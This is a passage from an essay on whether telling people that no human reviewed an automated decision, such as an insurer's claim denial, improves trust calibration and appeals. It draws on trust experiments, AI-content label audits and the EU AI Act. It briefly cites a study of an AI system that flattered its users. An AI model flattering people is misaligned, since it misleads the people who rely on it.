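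The second row of the table should worry anyone who wants to reassure people by involving a human. If AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, so those applicants are in the same position as if AI had decided alone. Yet that arrangement was nearly as popular as one in which a human could see every application. Respondents may not have noticed the difference, and policyholders could likewise give the insurer credit for an employee who never opened their file.

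These choices were hypothetical, and respondents lost nothing by expressing a mild preference. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) put money at stake and found smaller effects. Their 1,191 participants in Britain wrote short applications about a maths task, then chose between a guaranteed £4 and a contest that paid £16 to the best-rated of four applicants and nothing to the others. When a human rated the applications, 33.4 per cent of women and 33.1 per cent of men entered the contest. When the AI model GPT-4o rated them alone, 28.8 per cent of women and 30.0 per cent of men entered.

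They also tried two mixed arrangements. When a human gave the final score after seeing the AI's, entry fell only slightly, to 31.0 per cent of women and 32.4 per cent of men, and neither fall was statistically significant. When the AI gave the final score after seeing a human's, only 29.8 per cent of women entered, almost as few as when the AI worked alone, even though a human had read and scored every application. The differences are small, but together with the hiring choices they suggest that people care more about who makes the final decision than about who read the case. In a nominal approval, the insurer's employee makes the final decision but has no time to read the case, so people may trust the approval much more than they should.

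Wang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on loans, in which adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people found the decision. They think the results probably differ because their own respondents compared who decides, not who supervises. If so, an insurer that replaced its approval step with a well-run monitoring team might protect policyholders better but get less credit for it.

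People don't always insist on a human. In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), American respondents choosing between a public servant and an AI program for welfare decisions were willing, on average, to accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections to get an answer one week sooner. In a study cited by BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market*, 78 per cent of job applicants preferred an AI interviewer, though an interviewer only gathers information for the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that people's sense of fairness depends heavily on the subject, the task and the stakes. It describes a 2018 experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms similarly when the task was mechanical, such as scheduling work. A policyholder might therefore not mind being told that no human reviewed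 the denial of a $350 blood test, but be outraged to be told the same about a denial of cancer treatment.

### When the news is bad

The job seekers in these experiments were considering systems that had not yet judged them, whereas a policyholder who opens a denial letter already knows the outcome. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them. People reacted less positively to an acceptance if an algorithm had made it, but who decided mattered less when the company rejected them, which was not what managers had predicted.

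In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?*, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains the result. People like to take credit for good news, and they find this easier if a person chose them. After bad news, they protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker, and they can blame either a person or a program.

People's preferences before a decision can also be a poor guide to how they react afterwards. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on redistributing money in which more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker. Participants still viewed decisions made by humans more favourably.

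The studies by Yalcin and colleagues should reassure the insurer, because they suggest that a label might anger people little more than the denial does. But supporters of the label want it to prompt appeals, which it may not do if it hardly changes how people feel. Even strong disapproval doesn't reliably lead to action. According to *Sue an algorithm?*, a news report on a survey by the research organisation RAND, people were more likely to see an AI's decisions as unfair and error-prone than identical decisions by a human. Yet 24.6 per cent were willing to sue after an AI rejected their job application, slightly fewer than the 27.5 per cent who would sue over a human's rejection. About 48 per cent said they would complain, appeal or join a class action after a rejection by AI, but saying so in a survey takes much less effort than collecting the paperwork.

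### Whether lower trust is a harm

A loss of trust harms people when it makes them turn down something good. The patients at Duke gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI's work, even though they preferred the AI's replies when the researchers compared the texts themselves. A patient who ignored sound advice because of the label would be worse off. Some of Bana and Boudreau's students may have passed up paid work that suited them, though they could also have reasonably guessed that software invites more competitors than an employer does.

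A denied policyholder who learns that nobody reviewed the claim loses the false belief that a doctor considered it. The insurer wasn't offering them anything that they might now refuse out of distrust. The label might still hurt them if it made them avoid treatment or ignore a later letter they needed to read. Otherwise, their loss of trust corrects a mistake that the signature encouraged.

Surveys of what recipients like are a poor way to choose a disclosure label. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their respondents to rank five ways of disclosing AI's role, and a third ranked the same one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That label would be misleading if the doctor had only clicked "send", though it would be accurate if the doctor had written most of the message. A company that picks the most popular wording may end up emphasising the role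 of a person it has removed from the process.

A deployer that doesn't disclose may be found out, and Ober reports that trust fell even further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. Whether disclosure is the safer policy therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduced trust in an insurer twice as much as disclosure did, the insurer would expect to lose less trust by staying silent if it thought exposure was less than 50 per cent likely. Cigna's program ran for years before reporters described it. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust from disclosure can encourage concealment and fall mainly on those who follow the rules.

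Trust may also matter less to an insurer than to a graphic designer, whose clients can leave. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer and can't easily change it. Even in hiring, people put up with systems they disapprove of. In a study by Wang and colleagues, respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI averaged 3.24 out of 5, while their belief that such hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. The threat of exposure probably won't persuade many insurers to print the label unless a regulator makes exposure likely.

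### From the label to a corrected denial

A label can improve a decision only if the recipient can contest the decision. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research showing that people find a process fairer if they have a legitimate way to challenge the result, and less fair if the same decision-maker hears the appeal. This sense of fairness can affect whether they accept the decision or contest it. An insurer that prints "No person reviewed your claim" above a prominent offer of an appeal might therefore calm some readers enough that they never appeal.

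Many appeals also work badly. The same paper cites a content moderation study in which social media users complained about unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no access to a human. Learning that software had removed their post would have changed little for these users, because they still could not get a person to look at it.

No study seems to show how many more people appeal when they learn that nobody reviewed their case, so the figures used here for the insurer's letters are assumed. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 200 wrongly denied policyholders appeal without the label and 15 per cent with it, and that 60 per cent of their appeals succeed. Appeals from this group then rise from 10 to 30, and corrected denials from 6 to 18. The 12 additional corrections are close to the net 11 errors that the hurried employee removed in the earlier example.

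Policyholders would not regard the two as equal. The employee's net figure reflects 60 wrong denials stopped before anyone received a letter, five times as many as the label corrects. At a catch rate of 5 per cent, though, the employee would stop only ten, and the label would do slightly better.

The cost of the label depends mostly on how many of the 9,800 people with correct denials appeal because of it. If the insurer spends half an hour on each appeal, at $100 an hour, the 12 corrections could cost very different amounts:

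| Appeal rate among people rightly denied | Extra appeals, including 20 from people wrongly denied | Extra hours | Cost per additional error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 20 | 10 | $83 |
| Rises from 5% to 7% | 216 | 108 | $900 |
| Rises from 5% to 15% | 1,000 | 500 | $4,167 |

In the last row, people with good and bad claims respond identically, so the extra appeals are no more likely to involve errors than a random sample of denials. The insurer would do better to pick files at random and review them properly before sending the letters. At the 80 per cent catch rate assumed earlier for half-hour reviews, that would cost $3,125 for each error stopped, and nobody would have to appeal. The label is therefore worth having as a way to find errors only if people with good claims respond to it more than others do. That may well happen, because they often have information that the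 software lacks.

Appeal reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly granted more than about 1.2 per cent of the 980 extra unfounded appeals in the last row, they would create more errors than the 12 they corrected. The half-hour reviewer in the earlier example overturned only 0.1 per cent of correct denials. At that rate, the 980 appeals would lead to about one mistaken payment, but reviewers may find it harder to refuse someone who has written a moving letter than to deny a claim based on a file.

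Appeals also burden the people who file them. If each appeal takes three hours of phone calls and paperwork, those 980 people would spend 2,940 hours on cases they should lose. Some might still be glad that a person looked, as the job seekers' choices suggest. But Wang and colleagues point out that they presented the right to another look as free of any burden, whereas real appeals involve delay, effort and uncertainty.

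An insurer could replace most of these assumptions with data by adding the disclosure to a random half of its denial letters. It would soon see whether total appeals rose. To learn whether people with good claims responded more, it would also have to audit some denials that nobody appealed. Online platforms could run the same test on notices about removed posts, and would need only a few days because they make millions of decisions.

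### Who gains from a right to appeal

In this example, 170 of the 200 wrongly denied policyholders don't appeal even with the label, and another 12 appeal and lose. The people who gain are likely to have free time, good health, fluent English and a cooperative doctor. Even van Terheyden, a physician, lost his first appeal.

The gain could be uneven. Suppose 100 of the 200 people can manage an appeal fairly easily and 100 can't, and the label raises the appeal rate from 8 to 26 per cent in the first group and from 2 to 4 per cent in the second. The overall rate still rises from 5 to 15 per cent and the label still leads to 12 more corrections, but about 11 of them go to the first group. The gap between the groups widens, even though both are better off.

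Confidence matters as well as resources. Irlenbusch and colleagues had the AI rate every application, including those of people who chose not to enter the contest. The AI gave its highest scores to women who had avoided competition in an earlier task, but these women underestimated their chances, and only 19 per cent entered when AI alone did the rating. People with strong claims may likewise take "No person reviewed your claim" to mean that arguing with the insurer is pointless.

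People who feel strongly about automation won't necessarily act on those feelings. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* reports that welfare claimants were more averse than other people to letting AI decide on benefits. Claimants have the most to lose from a wrong rejection, but they may have the least time and money to challenge it.

The insurer can narrow the gap by making appeals easier. It could attach a form that asks only for whatever the software found missing, or let people request a human review by ticking a box. If that raised the second group's appeal rate from 4 to 20 per cent, it would correct about ten more errors, though it would not help people who never open the letter. People whose denials were correct would tick the box too, so the insurer would have to pay for many more reviews.

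## Whether a label brings trust closer to actual reliability

People generally trust a decision less when they learn that AI made it, which is an improvement only if they trusted it too much before. To find out whether they did, we have to compare how often policyholders think their denials are wrong with how often the denials actually are wrong.

### Two ways to misjudge a decision

Suppose a policyholder thinks there is a probability *p* that their denial is right, and a share *q* of such denials are right. Their calibration error is *p* − *q*, and a negative error means they trust the denial too little. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of a denial when 98 per cent of such denials are right overtrusts it by 1.9 percentage points.

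A group of people can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which decisions are wrong. If 200 of 10,000 denials were wrong and every policyholder thought their own denial was 98 per cent likely to be right, their confidence would match the actual accuracy, but the 200 people wrongly denied would be as confident as everyone else.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For calibration, they grouped answers by how confident people were in them, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A calibration error of zero is perfect. For discrimination, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and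 1 for perfect discrimination. The 10,000 policyholders would have a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

In the experiment, 122 people read language models' explanations of their answers to quiz and exam questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's confidence matched accuracy more closely, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, when the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. The models are now old, but errors are probably no easier to spot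 in the more fluent text of newer ones.

Much of the research on this subject builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A policyholder, for example, relies on a claim denial by paying the bill and not appealing. Too much trust can lead people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did when its navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Too little can lead them to reject a machine that works, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

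Lee and See also sort the information behind trust into performance (how well a system works), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A review label gives readers information about process, so they have to guess how often the insurer is wrong unless they also see an error rate, which measures performance directly.

### What people did with more information

In most of the experiments, people repeatedly received a machine's advice and could accept or reject it. The results therefore apply better to the insurer's employee than to its policyholders, who each get one letter.

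A stated accuracy can change how much people trust a system even if the system behaves identically. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, and let them revise each prediction after seeing a model's. Some had read that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate on earlier data, and others had read no figure, but all saw the same predictions. The stated figure affected how often they switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right 80 per cent of the time, and the stated figure then mattered less. In a follow-up where the model was right only 55 per cent of the time, the stated figure had little or no effect once people knew this. A policyholder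 never gets such feedback, so a misleading figure in a denial letter could continue to affect how much they trust the system.

Even a poor accuracy figure can raise trust. In a deception-detection experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a model more when told it was 50 per cent accurate than when given no figure. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. A later experiment on the same kind of task, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that an accuracy statement and guidelines did not significantly raise trust, so the effect may depend on how researchers present the figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made the figure easier to understand but did not necessarily improve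 reliance.

Confidence scores for single cases have mostly produced disappointing results, though they ought to help more because people could save their doubts for the doubtful cases. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave people both the model's accuracy and its confidence in the speed-dating task. Confidence affected how likely people thought a prediction was to be right, but only accuracy reliably affected whether they followed it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) mentions one possible reason, which is that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate.

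In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half also saw whether the program was "highly" confident (90 per cent) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). These students followed the "somewhat" confident advice less often, so they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no confidence information.

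Pilots did benefit from confidence information in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter that the same paper describes. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting all of it was the better choice. The students' program was still right more often than not when it was only "somewhat" confident. A warning seems most useful if it changes what the reader should do, but an unreviewed denial is still 98 per cent likely to be right.

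People can learn to interpret a bad confidence signal with practice. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) improved over repeated trials even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But they needed many attempts, and few policyholders receive enough denials to learn from them.

Information about process has worked better, with limits. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a simulated ship with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. When the instructions explained which factors the aid considered, students followed its advice more and steered more safely than students in an earlier study. The researchers had also changed the aid, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. In a second experiment, adding confidence estimates brought no benefit. In the vehicle experiment, students who saw how the program reached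 its advice became better at telling good advice from bad, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. They rejected bad advice no more often than before.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making their answers more accurate. This happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when people saw an AI's explanation after its prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation had no effect on people's confidence, but a high certainty score from the AI increased it.

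Reviews of this research disagree. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, examined 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found a promising trend. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found a large improvement in accuracy. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. "Transparency" in these studies can mean a diagram of the system's reasoning or a single confidence score, so an average across them is weak evidence about the effect of a one-sentence disclosure in a letter. The more encouraging results come from information people could check against something they knew. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also cites research in which explanations improved reliance when they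 showed where and why an AI might fail.

### How much a yes-or-no label conveys

If all 10,000 letters carry the label "No person reviewed your claim", it can change how likely people think an error is, but it can't help anyone pick out the 200 wrong denials.

A label can be more useful when it appears on only some letters, because readers can then trust some letters more than others. In the earlier example, where reviewers properly examined half of the denials, 20 wrong denials remained among the reviewed letters and 100 among the others. A reader who trusted the reviewed letters more would have an AUC of 0.67. If the "reviewed" half had received only the four-second approval, which catches 30 per cent of errors in that example, 70 wrong denials would remain in that half and the AUC would be 0.54, barely better than guessing.

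The average error rates are also close. With the catch rate assumed earlier, the quick approval lowers the insurer's error rate from 2.00 to 1.89 per cent, so a label that distinguishes decisions with the quick approval from those without it conveys a difference of 0.11 percentage points. The rate of wrong denials, which is what matters to someone who has received a denial letter, falls from 2.0 to 1.4 per cent.

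Whether the label improves calibration therefore depends on what readers believed before seeing it and how strongly they react to it. The table shows four hypothetical readers in a scenario where the insurer ends the quick approvals when it introduces the label.

| Reader | Estimated chance of error, signed letter (true figure 1.4%) | Estimated chance of error, labelled letter (true figure 2.0%) | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
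|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought a doctor had checked, and adjusts a little | 0.1% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Thought a doctor had checked, and feels cheated | 0.1% | 10% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Never took the signature seriously | 2% | 2% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Already suspected the insurer | 5% | 15% | 3.6 | 13.0 |

For a reader who believed that a doctor had checked the denial, the label helps only if their new estimate falls between 0.7 and 3.3 per cent. Someone who has just learned that nobody opened their file could easily guess outside that narrow range.

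No experiment seems to have asked policyholders for these estimates. Some evidence suggests that people overrate human involvement. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), a study of an AI tool that analyses political speeches, people thought the tool was more accurate when they learned that humans were in the loop. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by researchers who study oversight, warns that a human presence with no effect can create "unwarranted trust" in an AI system.

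However, mentioning a human doesn't always have this effect. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), readers found an investment report least credible when its label attributed it to AI supervised by a human, although the labels made little difference overall. Credibility depended mostly on whether readers inferred that someone competent had already reviewed the report. A medical director's signature encourages that inference more than a vague reference to human supervision, so removing the signature may correct more overtrust.

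Readers may also react too weakly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them. A notice saying only that the system was AI had no detectable effect on how they saw it. Notices that described the flattery lowered trust, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. "No person reviewed your claim" is more specific than a plain AI notice, but it doesn't describe a flaw in the decision, so many readers might ignore it. People with a large unpaid bill may read more carefully than people in an experiment.

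### When the difference should change a decision

A more accurate belief has practical value if it changes what the policyholder should do. Assume again that an appeal takes three hours and succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the denial was wrong, and that the policyholder values the three hours at $60. Someone who knows nothing else about their case should appeal if the chance of error × 0.6 × the size of the claim exceeds $60. That means appealing claims above $5,000 if the error rate is 2 per cent, and above about $7,000 if it is 1.4 per cent. Knowing whether the employee clicked "approve" should therefore change the decision only for people with claims between those amounts.

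Knowing about a substantive review is worth more. In the earlier example, properly reviewed denials had an error rate of 0.4 per cent, and at that rate an appeal would be worthwhile only for claims above roughly $25,000. A label that separated these denials from unreviewed ones would matter to everyone with a claim between $5,000 and $25,000. But few people make this calculation, and a change in trust doesn't always change behaviour. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which people who trusted automation more were not reliably more likely to depend on it.

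### Adding an error rate

The insurer could print "No person reviewed your claim. In an independent audit, 2 of every 100 such denials were wrong." If readers believed the figure, all four people in the table would put the chance of a wrong denial at 2 per cent, whatever they had assumed about the signature. Giving the error rate as a frequency might also prevent the effect in which any accuracy figure raises trust.

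But the sentence could discourage people who have good reason to appeal. Suppose 150 of the 200 wrongly denied policyholders and 300 of the 9,800 correctly denied ones have evidence that is missing from the insurer's file, such as a record of an earlier treatment. Among these 450 people, a third of the denials are wrong. That is high enough to justify an appeal even over a $350 blood test, which on the assumptions above requires about a 29 per cent chance that the denial is wrong. Anyone in this group who applied the 2 per cent figure to their own case would give up too easily. They could judge their chances better if the insurer also listed in the letter what the software had failed to find.

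*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It criticises treating AI-assisted decisions mainly as a problem of trust calibration, and argues that people and AI tools should uncover and contest uncertainties together. The criticism seems right for the insurer's letters. A policyholder who correctly believes that 2 per cent of denials are wrong has well-calibrated trust, but if her own denial is one of them and she pays the bill, she still loses $350.

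To print a separate probability of error on each letter, the insurer would need software that can distinguish its wrong denials from its correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well language models make this distinction when answering factual questions and finds that AUC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers. With scores of that quality, many wrong denials would carry reassuring numbers. The scores would be more useful inside the company, for choosing which denials a person should review.

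Readers could easily mistake a reversal rate for the share of all denials that are wrong. In the earlier example, one in five of 500 appeals succeeded. That figure still helps someone decide whether to appeal, provided that their case resembles earlier appeals. But publishing it could make it out of date. If it led another 1,000 people with mostly weak cases to appeal and only 20 of them won, the overall success rate would fall to 8 per cent, and the next letters would need a new number.

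## How labels for AI-generated content have worked

Social media platforms with billions of users have been labelling AI-generated posts for more than two years, which is the largest test so far of telling people about automation. Publishers in the European Union must now label certain AI-written texts unless a person has reviewed them, which is closer to disclosing a lack of human review.

### How many posts got a label

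In 2024, Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" to Facebook and Instagram posts when it detected signs of AI use in the file. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and in July Meta changed it to "AI info". The new wording is harder to dispute, but readers learn less from it because it can appear on both a retouched portrait and an invented scene. An insurer that received complaints about the notice "No person reviewed your claim" might similarly change it to "Review information".

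To label a post, a platform has to know that AI made it. The creator may disclose this, or the file may contain a machine-readable signal from the tool that produced it. One such signal is Content Credentials, a record of a file's origin that many technology companies have agreed to support. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested five platforms by uploading 516 AI-generated posts. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. The Washington Post posted one AI-generated video on eight platforms, and only YouTube gave any indication of where it came from.

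Testers can also look for AI-generated posts that are already circulating. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded files from ten AI tools and also searched 500 existing posts for deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or altered images and videos that a viewer could mistake for genuine ones.

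| Audit | What the auditors checked | What carried a label |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI-generated posts in search results | About half on TikTok, 3 of 13 on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Uploads to five platforms | 169 of 516 |
| Indicator, early 2026 | More than 200 AI-generated files, uploaded to the same platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 15 of 105 on Instagram |
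| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 of 59 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes found with search terms such as "war" and "flood" | 14 of 43 |

Platforms seem to be improving at labelling. Instagram labelled 14 per cent of Indicator's uploads in early 2026 and 82 per cent (14 of 17) in September, although the two audits used different AI tools. The September test was also easy, because 15 of the 17 files contained signals that free tools could detect and the researchers had not tried to remove them. TikTok and YouTube still failed to label any of the files made with OpenAI's tools.

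The low rate of labeling on deepfakes (14 of 43) is more worrying, because these posts concerned subjects on which a fake could do real harm, and half of those with available figures had at least 160,000 views. Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers found by searching for terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". People who mention AI in their captions may be more willing to label their posts and less likely to strip out the signals. If so, labels are most reliable on posts whose captions already tell readers that AI was used.

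The 33 per cent rate is uncertain because the researchers had to judge by eye which posts were fake. They probably missed the most convincing ones, and five posts they had classed as unclear or genuine carried an AI label.

Even when a platform labels a post, some readers never see the label. In the wider collection of 10,722 posts from which the 500 came, only 60 per cent of Instagram's AI labels were visible without opening the post's description. Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's website did not display the labels at all in June 2025. It did display them by August 2026. Outsiders cannot use the EU's public database of moderation decisions to check the platforms' performance, because it has no way to filter for labels.

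China has made labels compulsory and punished people for leaving them off. Its rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible and hidden labels, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. In February 2026 regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 pieces of content, TechNode (2026) reports. Two months later they ordered two apps and a website owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to comply with the rules, according to Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). They also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). By May, China had removed 98,000 accounts, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

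These figures show that the Chinese authorities enforce the rules, but not what share of AI-generated content carries a label. A rise in penalties could mean that more people are breaking the rules or that more officials are looking for violations. The February campaign also covered impersonation and invented news stories, which would have been harmful even with a label. Similarly, an insurance regulator could fine 100 companies for hiding that no one reviewed their denials, and policyholders still wouldn't know how far to trust a denial letter without a label.

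### What the labels did to readers

Readers believe content slightly less when it is labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments, run in 2023 and 2024 with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average. The effect was similar for true and false headlines, and for headlines that a human had written. Labelling false headlines as false had more than three times the effect, at 9.33 points.

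The second experiment tested why. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, others that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only among participants who read that AI did everything and those who received no explanation. Readers who get no explanation therefore seem to assume that no human was involved.

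Given that assumption, many policyholders may take "We used AI in assessing your claim" to mean that nobody looked at their file, even though the notice doesn't mention review. An insurer that pays for real review therefore has a reason to describe it, because with a plain AI notice it could lose as much trust as a competitor that reviews nothing.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a random sample of British adults instead of volunteers from an online panel. The label again lowered perceived accuracy, but its other effects were limited.

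The wording of a label affects how people respond. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". It had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the other labels made them less willing to share it. In the second experiment, the largest drop in belief (0.34 standard deviations) came from a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people.

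All of these images were misleading, so the experiments can't show how much the stronger labels would harm honest posts. But like the experiment on flattering AI, they suggest that people respond more to being told what is wrong with something than to being told how it was made. A policyholder might therefore react more strongly to "We found no record of an earlier treatment and did not ask your doctor for one" than to "No person reviewed your claim".

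A label can also change what people know about a message without changing how much it persuades them. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the label made no significant difference to this increase. Given the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the increase by up to about 1.7 points compared with no label.

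The arguments relied on evidence that readers could judge without knowing who wrote them, and the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views. Someone who reads "not medically necessary" in a denial letter has less to judge and mostly has to decide whether to trust whoever reached that conclusion, so the source may matter more. Still, the experiment suggests that people who understand and believe a label may not act on it. Deepfakes may be even harder to counteract. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that such videos still influenced people who had received a warning.

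In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 per cent of participants who saw no label thought a human had written the argument, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The students and patients in earlier experiments seemed to assume a human by default. If that assumption is fading as AI becomes common, an unsigned denial letter may mislead fewer people than it once did, and signed letters would account for a larger share of the people misled.

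Experiments also disagree on how labels affect unlabelled content. An *implied truth effect* occurs when warnings on some false items make people more inclined to believe false items without a warning. Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect in both their experiments and found no significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts, each with a claim and a picture, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the claims were true, and half of the true claims and half of the false ones came with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI-generated pictures, and the last saw labelling that was wrong on a third of the posts. The labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI-generated pictures.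 But people who saw labels were also more likely to doubt true claims with AI-generated pictures and to believe false claims with real photographs.

People apparently treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it concerned only the picture. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI-generated pictures, which participants correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without one. Overall, though, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, lowering their scores from roughly 0.63 to 0.61 on the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing. The effect appeared for pictures and not for headlines, possibly because a real photograph looks like evidence for a claim in a way that a human-written headline doesn't.

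Policyholders could make a similar mistake if the insurer labelled only some of its unreviewed denials. In the earlier example, 20 wrong denials remained among the 5,000 that it had properly reviewed and 100 among the other 5,000. If it labelled every unreviewed denial, 0.4 per cent of the letters without a label would be wrong. If it labelled only a third of them, about the rate for deepfakes in the 2026 audit, 8,333 letters would go out without a label and about 87 of those, or 1.04 per cent, would be wrong. Policyholders who took a missing label as proof of review would underestimate the chance of an error by more than half. About 67 policyholders would be wrongly denied without review and not receive the label that would have given them a reason to appeal.

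### When only unreviewed text needs a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, sets different disclosure rules for deepfakes and text. Deployers generally have to disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated, even if a person has reviewed it. They also have to disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In practice, the label on text therefore distinguishes unreviewed AI-generated text from both reviewed AI-generated text and text written by people.

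The exemption would be worthless if a click were enough to qualify for it, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar does not count, nor does having an editorial policy, running the text through another automated system, or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". For editorial control, the person in charge must also have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

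This comes close to the definition of substantive review used here. The guidelines cover competence and authority directly. They don't set a minimum time or list the materials a reviewer must have, but checking facts takes both time and sources, so the insurer's employee, at four seconds a file, would fail the test.

Under the guidelines, the exemption no longer applies if AI substantially changes a text after an editor has approved it. A rule for decisions would need a similar provision. Otherwise, an insurer could have a doctor review a denial and then let its software replace the stated reason before posting the letter.

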